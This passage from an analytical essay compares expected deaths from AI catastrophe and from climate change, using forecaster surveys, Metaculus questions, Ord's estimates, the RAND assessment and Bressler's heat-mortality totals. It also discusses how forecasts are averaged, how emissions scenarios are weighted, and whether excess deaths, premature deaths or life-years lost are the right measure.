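| LEAP experts, slow progress | 17 to 166 million | AI, 3× to 33× | AI, 2× to 18× | Unclear | Unclear | **Climate, 6× to 60×** |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% | 32 million | AI, 6× | AI, 3.5× | **Climate, 1.3×** | **Climate, 2.6×** | **Climate, 32×** |
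| Skeptical group, 0.12% | 10 million | AI, 2× | AI, 1.1× | **Climate, 4×** | **Climate, 8×** | **Climate, 100×** |

Most of the expert medians imply more expected deaths from AI than every climate total up to 83 million. The exception is the LEAP forecast for slow progress, where the comparison depends on how many people a typical catastrophe would kill. Even the skeptical group's 0.12% implies slightly more expected deaths from AI than from climate change if the world limits warming to 2.4 °C and only deaths from temperature count.

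The superforecasters' 32 million falls between Bressler's two totals, so whether it is larger than the climate figure depends on how much the world warms. A straight line between those totals reaches 32 million at about 2.9 °C. Bressler's deaths rise faster as warming increases, so the two figures are probably equal at a slightly higher temperature, around 3 °C. That is close to the middle of the 2.1 to 3.9 °C range that the world's current path leads to.

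Small changes in what the analyst includes can also reverse the superforecasters' result. Adding a 1% chance of famines and wars that kill 2 billion people to Bressler's lower total gives climate change 29 million expected deaths, almost as many as AI. But the superforecasters also expected AI catastrophes short of extinction, and including those raises the AI figure to at least 46 million.

Comparing the superforecasters' AI estimate with their own climate estimate would be better, since people who doubt dramatic AI scenarios may also doubt dramatic climate scenarios. According to *Superforecasting long-term risks and climate change*, almost all the superforecasters who studied the question thought catastrophic effects were quite possible but extinction was not. They also saw some chance of billions of deaths. Without a probability for those deaths, nobody can say which danger the superforecasters'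 views imply has more expected deaths.

If Parncutt's estimate of a billion climate deaths is right, climate change has the larger expected death toll in every row except the concerned group's. AI would need at least a 12% chance of killing everyone to exceed that estimate. But a billion is far higher than any modelled total. Without Parncutt's column, the climate totals differ by a factor of 17, while the AI estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, so most disagreement about which number is larger comes from disagreement about AI.

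The estimates in the rows and columns do not yet cover the same period. Hubinger's 10%, for example, covers a decade, while Parncutt's billion deaths would occur over one to two centuries. Some cells would change if all the estimates covered the same years.

AI's expected death toll is larger almost entirely because of the possibility of extinction or something close to it. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) opens with a Russian drone in Ukraine that selected its final target without a human decision and killed three civilians. Autonomous weapons are a serious concern, but they would have to kill 250,000 people a year to match even WHO's partial estimate of deaths from climate change. Someone who thinks AI will never do worse than this should expect climate change to kill more people.

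### Ord's estimates

The best-known pair of estimates is from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. These are his own judgments after reviewing the evidence. He has explained the AI figure as roughly a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that this goes badly for humanity.

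Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

These figures are probabilities of existential catastrophe, so they don't show that AI will kill a hundred times as many people as climate change in expectation. An existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends, and many people could live through one. The climate figure also excludes nearly all the deaths that climate researchers study. Heat could kill 83 million people this century without threatening humanity's long-term future, and those deaths would not affect Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

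If every existential catastrophe meant extinction, Ord's figures would give 830 million expected deaths from AI and 8.3 million from climate change, a ratio of 100 to 1. Adding Bressler's 83 million deaths raises the climate total to about 91 million and lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, which the site combines into a community prediction. In 2018 a user called Tamay began the *Ragnarök Question Series*, which asks what would be responsible for a global catastrophe, defined as a fall in the world's population of at least 10% within five years.

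In June 2026, a community of 468 forecasters gave AI a 25% chance of being the cause, according to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. Metaculus' most recent figures for the other causes, from August 2025, were 10% for climate change or geoengineering (deliberate attempts to alter the climate) and 23% for nuclear war. The climate forecasts ranged from 2% to 40%, so forecasters disagreed a lot about that cause.

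On these figures, AI is 2.5 times as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe. Converting this into expected deaths requires two more forecasts. One is the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which was 35% in October 2025 according to Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). That makes the chance of an AI catastrophe 35% × 25%, or 8.75%, and the chance of a climate catastrophe 35% × 10%, or 3.5%.

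The two dangers differ more in severity. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by at least 95%. For a climate disaster the figure was 1%. If every lesser catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity, the expected shares killed are:

AI: 8.75% × (30% × 95% + 70% × 10%) ≈ 3.1%

Climate change: 3.5% × (1% × 95% + 99% × 10%) ≈ 0.38%

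In a population of 8.3 billion, these are about 258 million expected deaths from AI and 32 million from climate change. The AI figure is now eight times the climate figure, instead of 2.5 times.

The climate figure counts only collapses in which the population falls by a tenth within five years. The slow toll that climate researchers project would never meet that threshold. Even the 7.3 million deaths a year that Carleton and colleagues project for the end of a century of very high emissions would amount to less than half a percent of humanity over five years. Adding Bressler's estimate of 83 million deaths to the 32 million gives 115 million, which reduces the ratio of expected AI deaths to climate deaths to slightly more than two.

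Metaculus forecasts have also changed a lot. In October 2024, forecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 68% chance of reducing the population by at least 95%, more than twice the later figure. The chance that AI would be the cause of a catastrophe was 37% that month and 36.9% in January 2025. The same calculation with the October 2024 forecasts gives about 625 million expected deaths from AI. This total fell by more than half in less than two years, while AI was advancing rapidly. One possible reason is that different people were answering, since the number of forecasters on the severity question grew from 226 to 309.

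Some of the site's forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025 the community gave a 1% chance that humans would go extinct from any cause before 2100 (*Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, jzima, 2017). Yet it gave a 2% chance that AI alone would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by then, according to a list of related questions beside *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Both forecasts can be right only if some people survive until 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI reduces humanity to that level.

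*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes a larger gap. At the time, the extinction question stood at 0.3%, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Metaculus's own prediction, a separate combination of the same forecasts, implied 3.66%. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a 95% fall would still leave about 400 million people alive. But they imply that an event that killed nearly everyone would almost always leave some survivors.

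Different people answer each question, which probably explains some of the inconsistency. The incentives for accuracy are also weak, because nobody would be alive to deduct points from a forecaster who wrongly predicted survival. The Ragnarök questions are therefore reasonable evidence that this community considers AI more dangerous than climate change, but poor evidence of how much more dangerous.

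### The US government's assessment

In 2022 the US Congress required the government to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the work to RAND. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research on six hazards. They estimated likelihoods and consequences "where feasible", and their summary does not give a single ranking by expected deaths.

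| Hazard | Likelihood in the summary |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized destruction about once in 100 years, global destruction about once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% |
| Climate change | 2 °C of warming likely; more than 4 °C less than 1% likely |
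| Pandemics | No number |
| AI | No number; "deeply uncertain" |

The precise estimates are for hazards that have left a physical record, such as asteroid impacts. Even if every impact large enough for global destruction killed all 8.3 billion people, one impact every 10 million years would average 830 deaths a year. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

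The team gave two reasons for not basing the assessment mainly on probabilities. Several of the hazards are too new or too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probability with confidence, and asking experts in a structured way would probably not solve this. The hazards also arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The team instead asked the same questions about each hazard, including how it could cause harm and how good the evidence is, and looked at damage to ecosystems, societies and human capabilities as well as deaths.

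This is a reasonable way to prepare for disasters, but it gives people who have to choose between hazards no common measure for comparing them. The summary is also somewhat inconsistent. It gives the range of published estimates for nuclear war, even though that range is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. It could have done the same for AI, with a warning about the evidence.

Willis and colleagues list AI's effect on other hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, among its most significant consequences. If AI made a climate disaster worse, it would be hard to decide whether to count the deaths under AI or climate change, just as it would be hard to classify deaths in a war that AI helped to start.

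Their climate estimate also affects the comparison with Bressler. If warming above 4 °C has less than a 1% chance, Bressler's figure of 83 million deaths at 4.1 °C describes a very unlikely scenario. The columns for lower climate death totals then matter more, and those totals make it easier for expected deaths from AI to be the larger number.

Roger Pielke, a political scientist who writes about climate policy, concludes from RAND's assessment that climate change is not an existential risk and should not overshadow dangers that are. In *Global Existential Risks*, he quotes a passage from its climate chapter that sets the threshold for catastrophe at the deaths of a quarter of humanity, or about 2 billion people. RAND's researchers judged that climate change would not reach that threshold even if all the deaths over a century were counted together. They added that no published study had suggested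 a single event on that scale, and they saw no evidence that climate change could kill that many people indirectly, such as through a collapse of the world's food supply.

RAND's claim about published studies is too strong, because Richards, Gauch and Allwood had already published an estimate of six billion deaths from starvation. RAND's researchers did have good reasons to give that estimate little weight.

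Climate change could have more expected deaths than AI even if Pielke's conclusion is correct. Eighty-three million deaths are 1% of humanity, far below RAND's threshold of a quarter, but more than twice the 32 million expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI.

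## How should conflicting estimates and scenarios be averaged?

The way an analyst averages conflicting forecasts and emissions scenarios can change expected deaths severalfold, even if nobody changes a forecast.

### One set of forecasts, three averages

In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the probability that various causes would each directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Six of them gave forecasts for AI, which were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. Three gave forecasts for climate change, which were 5%, 1% and 3%.

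The *simple mean* is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, and the *median* is the middle one. The *geometric mean of odds* takes more steps. It first turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

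| Average | AI | Climate change | AI ÷ climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 2.5% | 3.9 |
| Median | 13% | 3% | 4.3 |
| Simple mean | 17.3% | 3% | 5.8 |

Samotsvety used the geometric mean of odds. With that method, AI is about four times as likely as climate change to cause such a disaster, compared with almost six times with the simple mean. Using different averaging methods for the two risks could give any ratio from 3.2 to 7.

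The choice of averaging rule matters more for AI than for climate change because the AI forecasts are further apart. The two highest forecasts account for 72% of the simple mean, while the geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to the lowest. If the forecaster who gave 1% had given 0.01% instead, the simple mean would fall only from 17.3% to 17.2%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall by half, to 4.8%.

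The same choice can come up inside one person's head. One forecaster wrote of wavering between 0.2% and 20% for AI and considered taking a geometric average of the two, which gives about 2%. A simple mean would have given about 10%. Another reached a high figure by weighting two scenarios. This forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and gave AI a 70% chance of killing a million people in a year if it did and 20% if it did not:

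0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

None of the ratios in the table is a ratio of expected deaths. If climate change killed a steady 250,000 people a year, as WHO estimates for 2030 to 2050, the total over ten years would be 2.5 million, but no single year would come near the threshold. The 3% for climate change therefore covers only a larger disaster, such as a famine or a war over water. For AI, a 17.3% chance of at least a million deaths implies at least 173,000 expected deaths, a minimum far below the 2.5 million that the climate forecasts leave out. The expected toll from AI could be thousands of times higher than that minimum, because the question covered any toll of a million or more.

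The categories also overlap. If somebody used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. Some of the forecasters were unsure whether a war caused by AI should count under AI, so part of the gap between 1% and 40% may come from different readings of the question.

### Why expected deaths call for the simple mean

Suppose that an analyst considers each of n forecasters equally likely to be right, and that the disaster would kill D people. There is then a 1/n chance that the first forecaster's probability is the correct one, a 1/n chance that the second's is, and so on. Expected deaths are:

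(1/n) × p₁ × D + (1/n) × p₂ × D + … + (1/n) × pₙ × D = (simple mean of the probabilities) × D

The geometric mean and the median can both give a low answer even when there is a good chance that a forecaster with a high estimate is right. With the geometric mean, a single forecaster who answers exactly 0% makes the group's result zero, whatever the others answer and however many lives are at stake.

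The averaging method makes a large difference for the estimates in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The group concerned about AI put the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The simple mean is 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. If every existential catastrophe meant extinction, these averages would imply about 835 million and 141 million expected deaths.

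Someone who trusts the skeptics more should give them more weight, but this lowers the answer less than one might think. If the skeptics are nine times as likely to be right as the concerned group, the weighted mean is:

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

That is still higher than the geometric mean, which gave both groups equal weight.

The choice of average also matters for surveys. If every answer in AI Impacts' survey of researchers were about extinction alone, the median of 5% would give 415 million expected deaths and the mean of 16.2% would give 1.3 billion. Most published comparisons use medians because a few careless or extreme answers have little effect on them.

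### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds because it has done better in tests. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of pooling forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the simple mean and the median. It also did slightly better on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, where its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.116, against 0.122 for the simple mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice of average, since the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130 without that weighting.

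These tests are weak evidence about extinction. In the earlier years of the Metaculus data, the community's forecasts were too close to 50%, so almost any rule that pushed them towards 0% or 100% would have improved the score. The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the score and a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000001. But the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of extinction is about 75 million expected deaths.

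A better argument for the geometric mean of odds is that very low or very high forecasts often come from people who know more. Suppose an outsider with no idea gives an event 10%, while an insider who has seen the evidence gives it 1 in 10,000. The simple mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 1,000, so the insider's knowledge barely affects it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 0.3% in the first case and 1% in the second.

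If forecasters agree on how much new evidence changes the odds, the geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether an analyst pools their forecasts before or after the update. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 1%, and both agree that a new discovery triples the odds. Their new probabilities are 25% and 2.9%. Pooling the old forecasts and then tripling the odds gives 9.1%, as does pooling the new forecasts. With the simple mean, the first method gives 14.9% and the second gives 14.0%.

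Critics reply that the discovery should also change how much the analyst trusts each forecaster. The one who gave 10% found the discovery less surprising, and so deserves slightly more trust afterwards. If the analyst adjusts the weights for this, the simple mean gives 14.9% by both routes. The geometric mean of odds passes the test only if the analyst leaves the weights unchanged, which ignores what the evidence shows about who is reliable.

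The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a different objection. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get one third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. This matters for expected deaths because the formula needs probabilities that add up to one. An analyst can rescale them, but the probability of one event then depends on which other events the experts were asked about.

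Readers who replied to the essay gave a good counterexample. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the simple mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent investment. One reader also simulated experts who watched the same process but stopped watching at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the simple mean.

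The lottery example shows that equal weights can be foolish, but it does not show that the arithmetic mean is the wrong rule. Anyone who understands lotteries would give the tenth person's estimate almost no weight, which would bring the weighted mean close to 1 in 100 million. It is much harder to judge how much to trust each estimate for AI because nobody knows the equivalent of the number of tickets.

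Sometimes no average of the forecasts is right, because the best estimate lies outside their range. Suppose two experts start at 50%, find separate pieces of evidence against an event, and each move to 25%. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should go lower than either expert, to 10%.

The better rule for AI depends on why the forecasters disagree. The geometric mean of odds may come closer to what a well-informed person would believe if the forecasters have different information about the same question, but the simple mean is correct if they hold rival theories and only one can be right. The disagreement about AI looks more like one between rival theories, since months of sharing arguments and evidence in the Persuasion Tournament hardly narrowed it. The simple mean, with openly stated weights, is therefore the better choice for expected deaths.

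### Uncertain steps

Averaging also affects estimates that break the path to catastrophe into steps, as Carlsmith's does. Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that analysts had neglected how uncertain each step is. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least somewhat expert. The respondents gave a probability for each step between the invention of human-level AI and a catastrophe in which it escapes human control.

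Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took an answer for each step from a separately chosen random respondent and multiplied the answers together. The risk of catastrophe was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The headline result was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from the same survey when Bates ignored the uncertainty.

The 1.6% estimate is a geometric mean of odds. The simple mean of the same simulations is about 9.6%, six times as high. If every catastrophe is assumed to kill all 8.3 billion people, the geometric mean gives 133 million expected deaths and the simple mean gives 797 million.

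An invented example shows why the two come apart. Suppose there are six steps, and each has an equal chance of being 90% likely or 10% likely, independently of the others. In a typical case, three steps are likely and three are not:

0.9³ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.07%

The mean is more than 20 times as high. The average probability of each step is 50%, so the mean of the product is:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

More than half of this mean comes from the one case in 64 in which all six steps are 90% likely and the risk is 53%. A single unlikely step is enough to make the product of the six probabilities small, so the risk is well below the mean in most cases and far above it in a few.

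The mean would also be 1.6% if every step were known to be exactly 50% likely. Uncertainty about independent steps makes the typical result smaller without changing the mean, so it doesn't justify lowering an estimate of expected deaths. Bates is right that we may well live in a world where the risk is low, and that it would be valuable to find out whether we do. But an estimate of expected deaths must also include the possible worlds where the risk is high.

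Independence is a strong assumption. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to stop, for related reasons. If the six steps in the invented example are, with equal probability, either all 90% likely or all 10% likely, the mean rises from 1.6% to about 27%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together instead of mixing them, the simple mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, while the geometric mean of odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Under the simple mean, mixing had removed almost half of the expected deaths by combining some respondents' pessimism about one step with others' optimism about the next.

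Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly considers a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. Grossi argues that a person with no opinion about the layers should give disaster a higher probability than the model first suggests, because of how the layers depend on one another.

### Weighting emissions scenarios

The newest emissions scenarios come without probabilities, so an analyst who wants an expected death toll has to get the weights from another source. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, criticised a newspaper essay for wrongly calling these scenarios "forecasts".

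A common shortcut is to use the warming expected under current policies. Climate Action Tracker, which follows governments' climate policies, estimates 2.7 °C by 2100. According to its *Emissions Pathways*, this is the median of a low and a high set of current-policy scenarios, so it is already an average. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that the UN Environment Programme estimates up to 2.8 °C under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments fully carry out their pledges. Choosing between those two estimates requires judging whether governments will keep their pledges.

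Other analysts start with a large collection of scenarios and remove the unrealistic ones. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* started with more than 1,500. Only a minority matched what happened between 2015 and 2025, and 162 remained after further checks for feasibility, plausibility and sustainability. This filtering gives the rejected scenarios a weight of zero but does not establish how likely the remaining ones are. Weighting those equally would give more influence to the research teams that published the most scenarios.

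Very high emissions now look much less likely than they did when researchers produced many of the best-known estimates of deaths from climate change. RCP8.5, the scenario behind Carleton and colleagues' highest figures, assumed that coal use would roughly quintuple by 2100. But coal use has been fairly flat since 2013, and there may not be enough recoverable coal for such growth, according to Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios*. The IPCC has called the highest scenarios "considerably less likely" than before, though it did not rule them out. Fifteen years ago, most estimates of warming by 2100 were close to 3.5 or 4 °C, according to *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (Hausfather, 2025). Estimates have since fallen, and researchers still disagree about how much of the drop comes from better policy and technology and how much from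 the old scenarios being unrealistic.

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios for the next round of international climate modelling, and they reflect this change. They lead to between 1.6 and 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C for the previous set, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). The highest has about half the total carbon dioxide emissions of the old high scenarios. The medium one, which resembles today's policies, leads to 2.9 °C of warming.

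These are central estimates, and the climate may respond more strongly than expected. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from IAMC, the consortium of researchers who build such scenarios, the highest-emissions scenario could still lead to more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. The preprint *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* (2024) also concludes that 4 °C is hard to rule out under current policies, even though the central estimate is now below 3 °C. The weights therefore have to account for uncertainty in the climate's response as well as in emissions.

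The new scenarios also assume a poorer world, with average incomes in 2100 between 10% and 25% lower than in the old ones. Carleton and colleagues found that income growth prevents many heat deaths, so the same warming would probably kill more people in this poorer world. The lower warming in the new scenarios therefore reduces the death toll slightly less than it would if incomes were as high as in the old ones.

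Bressler's two totals show how much the weights matter. If 2.4 °C and 4.1 °C were the only possible outcomes, expected deaths from temperature by 2100 would be:

| Weight on 4.1 °C | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 million |
| 10% | 16.4 million |
| 50% | 46 million |

RAND's estimate of a less than 1% chance of more than 4 °C of warming fits the top row best. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI implies 32 million expected deaths, so climate change has more expected deaths only if 4.1 °C of warming gets a weight of more than about 30%. A weight that high is hard to defend with the current scenarios, though these totals leave out deaths from famine and war.

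### Average warming and average deaths

It is tempting to calculate the average warming first and then look up how many people would die at that temperature. This gives too low a figure if each additional degree kills more people than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warming is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 °C:

| Warming | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2 °C | 10 million |
| 3 °C | 30 million |
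| 4 °C | 90 million |

The average warming is 3 °C, at which 30 million people die. But the average number of deaths is:

(10 + 30 + 90) / 3 ≈ 43 million

The hot outcome has 60 million more deaths than the middle one, while the cool outcome has only 20 million fewer, so the differences do not cancel out. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. If deaths rose in a straight line, to 50 million at 4 °C, both methods would give 30 million. If people adapted so well that each additional degree killed fewer people than the last, the shortcut would overestimate deaths.

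The error grows with the uncertainty. If 3 °C had an 80% chance and the other two had 10% each, the average would be 34 million deaths, much closer to 30 million. Ruling out very high emissions can therefore lower expected deaths even if the most likely amount of warming stays the same. In most of the climate estimates, including Bressler's, each extra degree adds more deaths than the last, so using only the deaths at 2.7 °C is likely to understate the expected toll. A fat tail of extreme warming would increase the understatement further.

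### Comparing averages with averages

People who compare AI with climate change often weight one danger by its probability but not the other. In the following table, the weighted figures are the superforecasters' 32 million deaths for AI and the 16.4 million for climate change that results from giving 4.1 °C a 10% weight. The unweighted figures are 8.3 billion deaths for extinction and Bressler's 83 million for 4.1 °C.

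| AI | Climate change | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, 32 million | Weighted, 16.4 million | AI, 1.9× |
| Weighted, 32 million | Unweighted, 83 million | Climate, 2.6× |
| Unweighted, 8.3 billion | Weighted, 16.4 million | AI, about 500× |
| Unweighted, 8.3 billion | Unweighted, 83 million | AI, 100× |

Only the top row compares expected deaths. The second row discounts deaths from AI because the catastrophe probably won't happen, but treats 4.1 °C of warming as certain. The third row makes the opposite mistake, which is easy to make when a headline about billions of deaths from AI appears beside a projection for moderate warming. The bottom row treats both dangers alike, but it compares how bad the two outcomes would be without accounting for how likely they are. It also understates the worst climate scenarios, since 83 million is only a central estimate for 4.1 °C.

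## Excess over what, and whose deaths count?

Excess deaths are a good measure of a short disaster that most people survive. About 5 million more people died in 2020 than in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). That difference is a reasonable first estimate of the pandemic's first-year death toll. The same subtraction gives strange results for extinction, because nobody is left to die in later years.

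### Extinction and excess deaths

Suppose that AI kills everyone at the end of 2036. The UN's projections, which Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) reproduces year by year, imply that about 8.98 billion people will be alive then. They also imply that 6.77 billion people would have died between 2037 and 2100 anyway. Excess deaths by 2100 are therefore:

8.98 billion − 6.77 billion ≈ 2.2 billion

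The total keeps falling as the horizon moves further away:

| Horizon | Deaths without extinction, from 2037 | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 1.2 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2075 | 3.8 billion | 5.2 billion |
| 2100 | 6.8 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 2118 | 9.0 billion | About zero |
| 2150 | 12.9 billion | −3.9 billion |

The last two rows assume that deaths stay at the level projected for 2100, about 123 million a year. By this formula, human extinction would appear to have prevented almost four billion deaths by 2150, because the baseline includes the deaths of people born after 2036. If humanity dies out, those people are never born, and the formula counts their missing deaths as deaths prevented.

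Epidemiologists have met a milder form of this problem. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, criticised estimates of how many cancers night shifts cause in Britain. One of their objections was that every person dies exactly once, so nothing can add or remove a death. Suppose we follow 1,000 workers until all have died. If 200 would have died of cancer without night shifts and 300 do so with them, there are 100 more cancer deaths but 100 fewer deaths from other causes. Night shifts have changed when people die and what they die of, but over a long enough period the excess in total deaths is zero.

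With a horizon of 2100, a 10% chance of extinction in 2036 gives about 220 million expected excess deaths, a quarter of the 898 million that simple multiplication gives. That smaller number isn't comparable with Bressler's 83 million climate deaths, because Bressler counts premature deaths. Someone who dies in a heatwave in 2050 at the age of 80 would almost certainly have died by 2100 anyway, so their death adds nothing to excess deaths by that date. Using excess deaths for AI and premature deaths for climate change would raise the break-even probability from about 1% to almost 4%, only because the measures differ.

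### Premature deaths

Counting premature deaths solves the problem for extinction. Nearly all of the 8.98 billion people would die earlier than they otherwise would have, and the number stays the same whether the count stops in 2050 or 2150. People who multiply a probability by the world's population are using this measure, usually without saying so.

*The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* formalizes the distinction. The *excess fraction* includes only cases that would not have occurred during the study period without the hazard. The *etiologic fraction* also includes cases that would have occurred later in the same period anyway. The two can differ greatly when the period is long or the victims are old.

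Premature deaths from climate change are harder to count. *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld and Tuomisto, 2020) points out that death records cannot show how many deaths a hazard has brought forward. Suppose that 1,000 people breathe smoke and together lose 1,000 years of life. Each of them may have died a year early, which makes 1,000 premature deaths, or 50 of them may have died 20 years early and the smoke did the others no harm.

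The total number of years of life lost is easier to establish. Morfeld (2004) showed in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* that researchers can estimate it without bias if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable and the hazard never lengthens anyone's life. Smoke probably meets the second condition, but warming does not, because milder winters keep some people alive. Estimates of years lost to climate change therefore have to treat heat and cold separately.

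### Life-years lost

An average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. It is slightly too low, since people who have already reached 30 can expect to live beyond 73, but it is close enough here. If everyone died today, the loss would be:

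8.3 billion × 40 = 332 billion life-years

Most people who die of heat are old. In the summer of 2026, heat killed an estimated 50,391 people in 854 European cities, according to *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*. About 73% of them were at least 75 years old, and 45% at least 85. Fewer than 2% were under 45.

The pattern is different in the United States, which reported 2,391 heat-related deaths in 2024. The largest share, 21.1%, was among people aged 65 to 74, according to CDC's *QuickStats* (2026). Part of the difference may come from the method, because the American figure counts reported deaths, while the European one comes from a model that also includes deaths no doctor would have attributed to heat.

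Baccini, Kosatsky and Biggeri (2013), in *Impact of Summer Heat on Urban Population Mortality in Europe*, estimated the years of life lost to summer heat in 14 cities during the 1990s. Heat killed about 2,234 people a year in those cities. If each year's victims had been as healthy as other people their age, they would have lost 23,750 years of life in total, or 10.6 years each.

But many of the victims were not as healthy. After a hot spell, deaths often drop below normal for a few weeks, because the heat has already killed some of the people who would have died in those weeks. Epidemiologists call this *harvesting*. Baccini and colleagues measured it by comparing a hot day's effect on deaths over the next three days with its effect over the next 30. Using the longer window cut the estimated years of life lost by about three quarters, to 5,907 per calendar year, or 2.6 per death. A minority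 of the victims may have lost ten years or so each, and the majority a few weeks.

The correction is uncertain. For people over 75 in northern cities, the middle half of the plausible values for harvesting ran from 46% to 95%. A 30-day window also misses deaths that heat brought forward by several months, so even 2.6 years could be too high for these cities. That figure is probably too low for much of the world. *The health effects of hotter summers and heat waves* describes a study in which the excess deaths in London had cancelled out by the eleventh day, while the excess in Delhi lasted for three weeks. The researchers attributed the difference to heat in Delhi also killing children and other people who had not been close to death.

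An extinction would therefore cost its average victim about four times as many years as a European heat death if harvesting is ignored, and about 15 times as many if it is included. This is enough to change the order of some comparisons:

| Estimate | Deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters' 0.38% | 32 million | 1.3 billion |
| AI, skeptical group's 0.12% | 10 million | 400 million |
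| Bressler, 4.1 °C, 10.6 years per death | 83 million | 880 million |
| Bressler, 4.1 °C, 2.6 years per death | 83 million | 220 million |

On the superforecasters' estimate, climate change at 4.1 °C causes more expected deaths than AI, but AI causes a greater expected loss of life-years, whichever figure one uses for heat victims. Even the skeptical group's estimate exceeds Bressler's total after the allowance for harvesting. The break-even probability of extinction falls from 1% to between 0.07% and 0.27%.

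Hunger has the opposite effect. A small child who starves loses about 70 years at the world's average life expectancy, far more than the average victim of an extinction. WHO projects that in 2030 undernutrition will kill 95,000 children and heat will kill 38,000 older people. The children would lose about 6.7 million years of life and the older people about 400,000. Hunger would thus cause two and a half times as many deaths as heat but 16 times as many lost years. Bressler's totals leave out hunger, and this omission matters more in life-years than in deaths.

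Some people object to life-years because they make the death of an 85-year-old count for less than that of a 25-year-old. Anyone who thinks each death matters equally should use premature deaths instead. The choice between the two measures is a moral one, and the table shows that it has large consequences. Most published comparisons of AI and climate change use one measure with no mention of the choice.

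### Today's population or a future one?

A later extinction would kill more people. The UN's main projection peaks at just under 10.3 billion people in 2084, so a 10% chance of extinction in that year means about 1.03 billion expected deaths instead of 830 million. Forecasts of extinction "by 2100" rarely include a probability for each year, but because the population changes slowly, the choice of date changes the AI total by at most a quarter.

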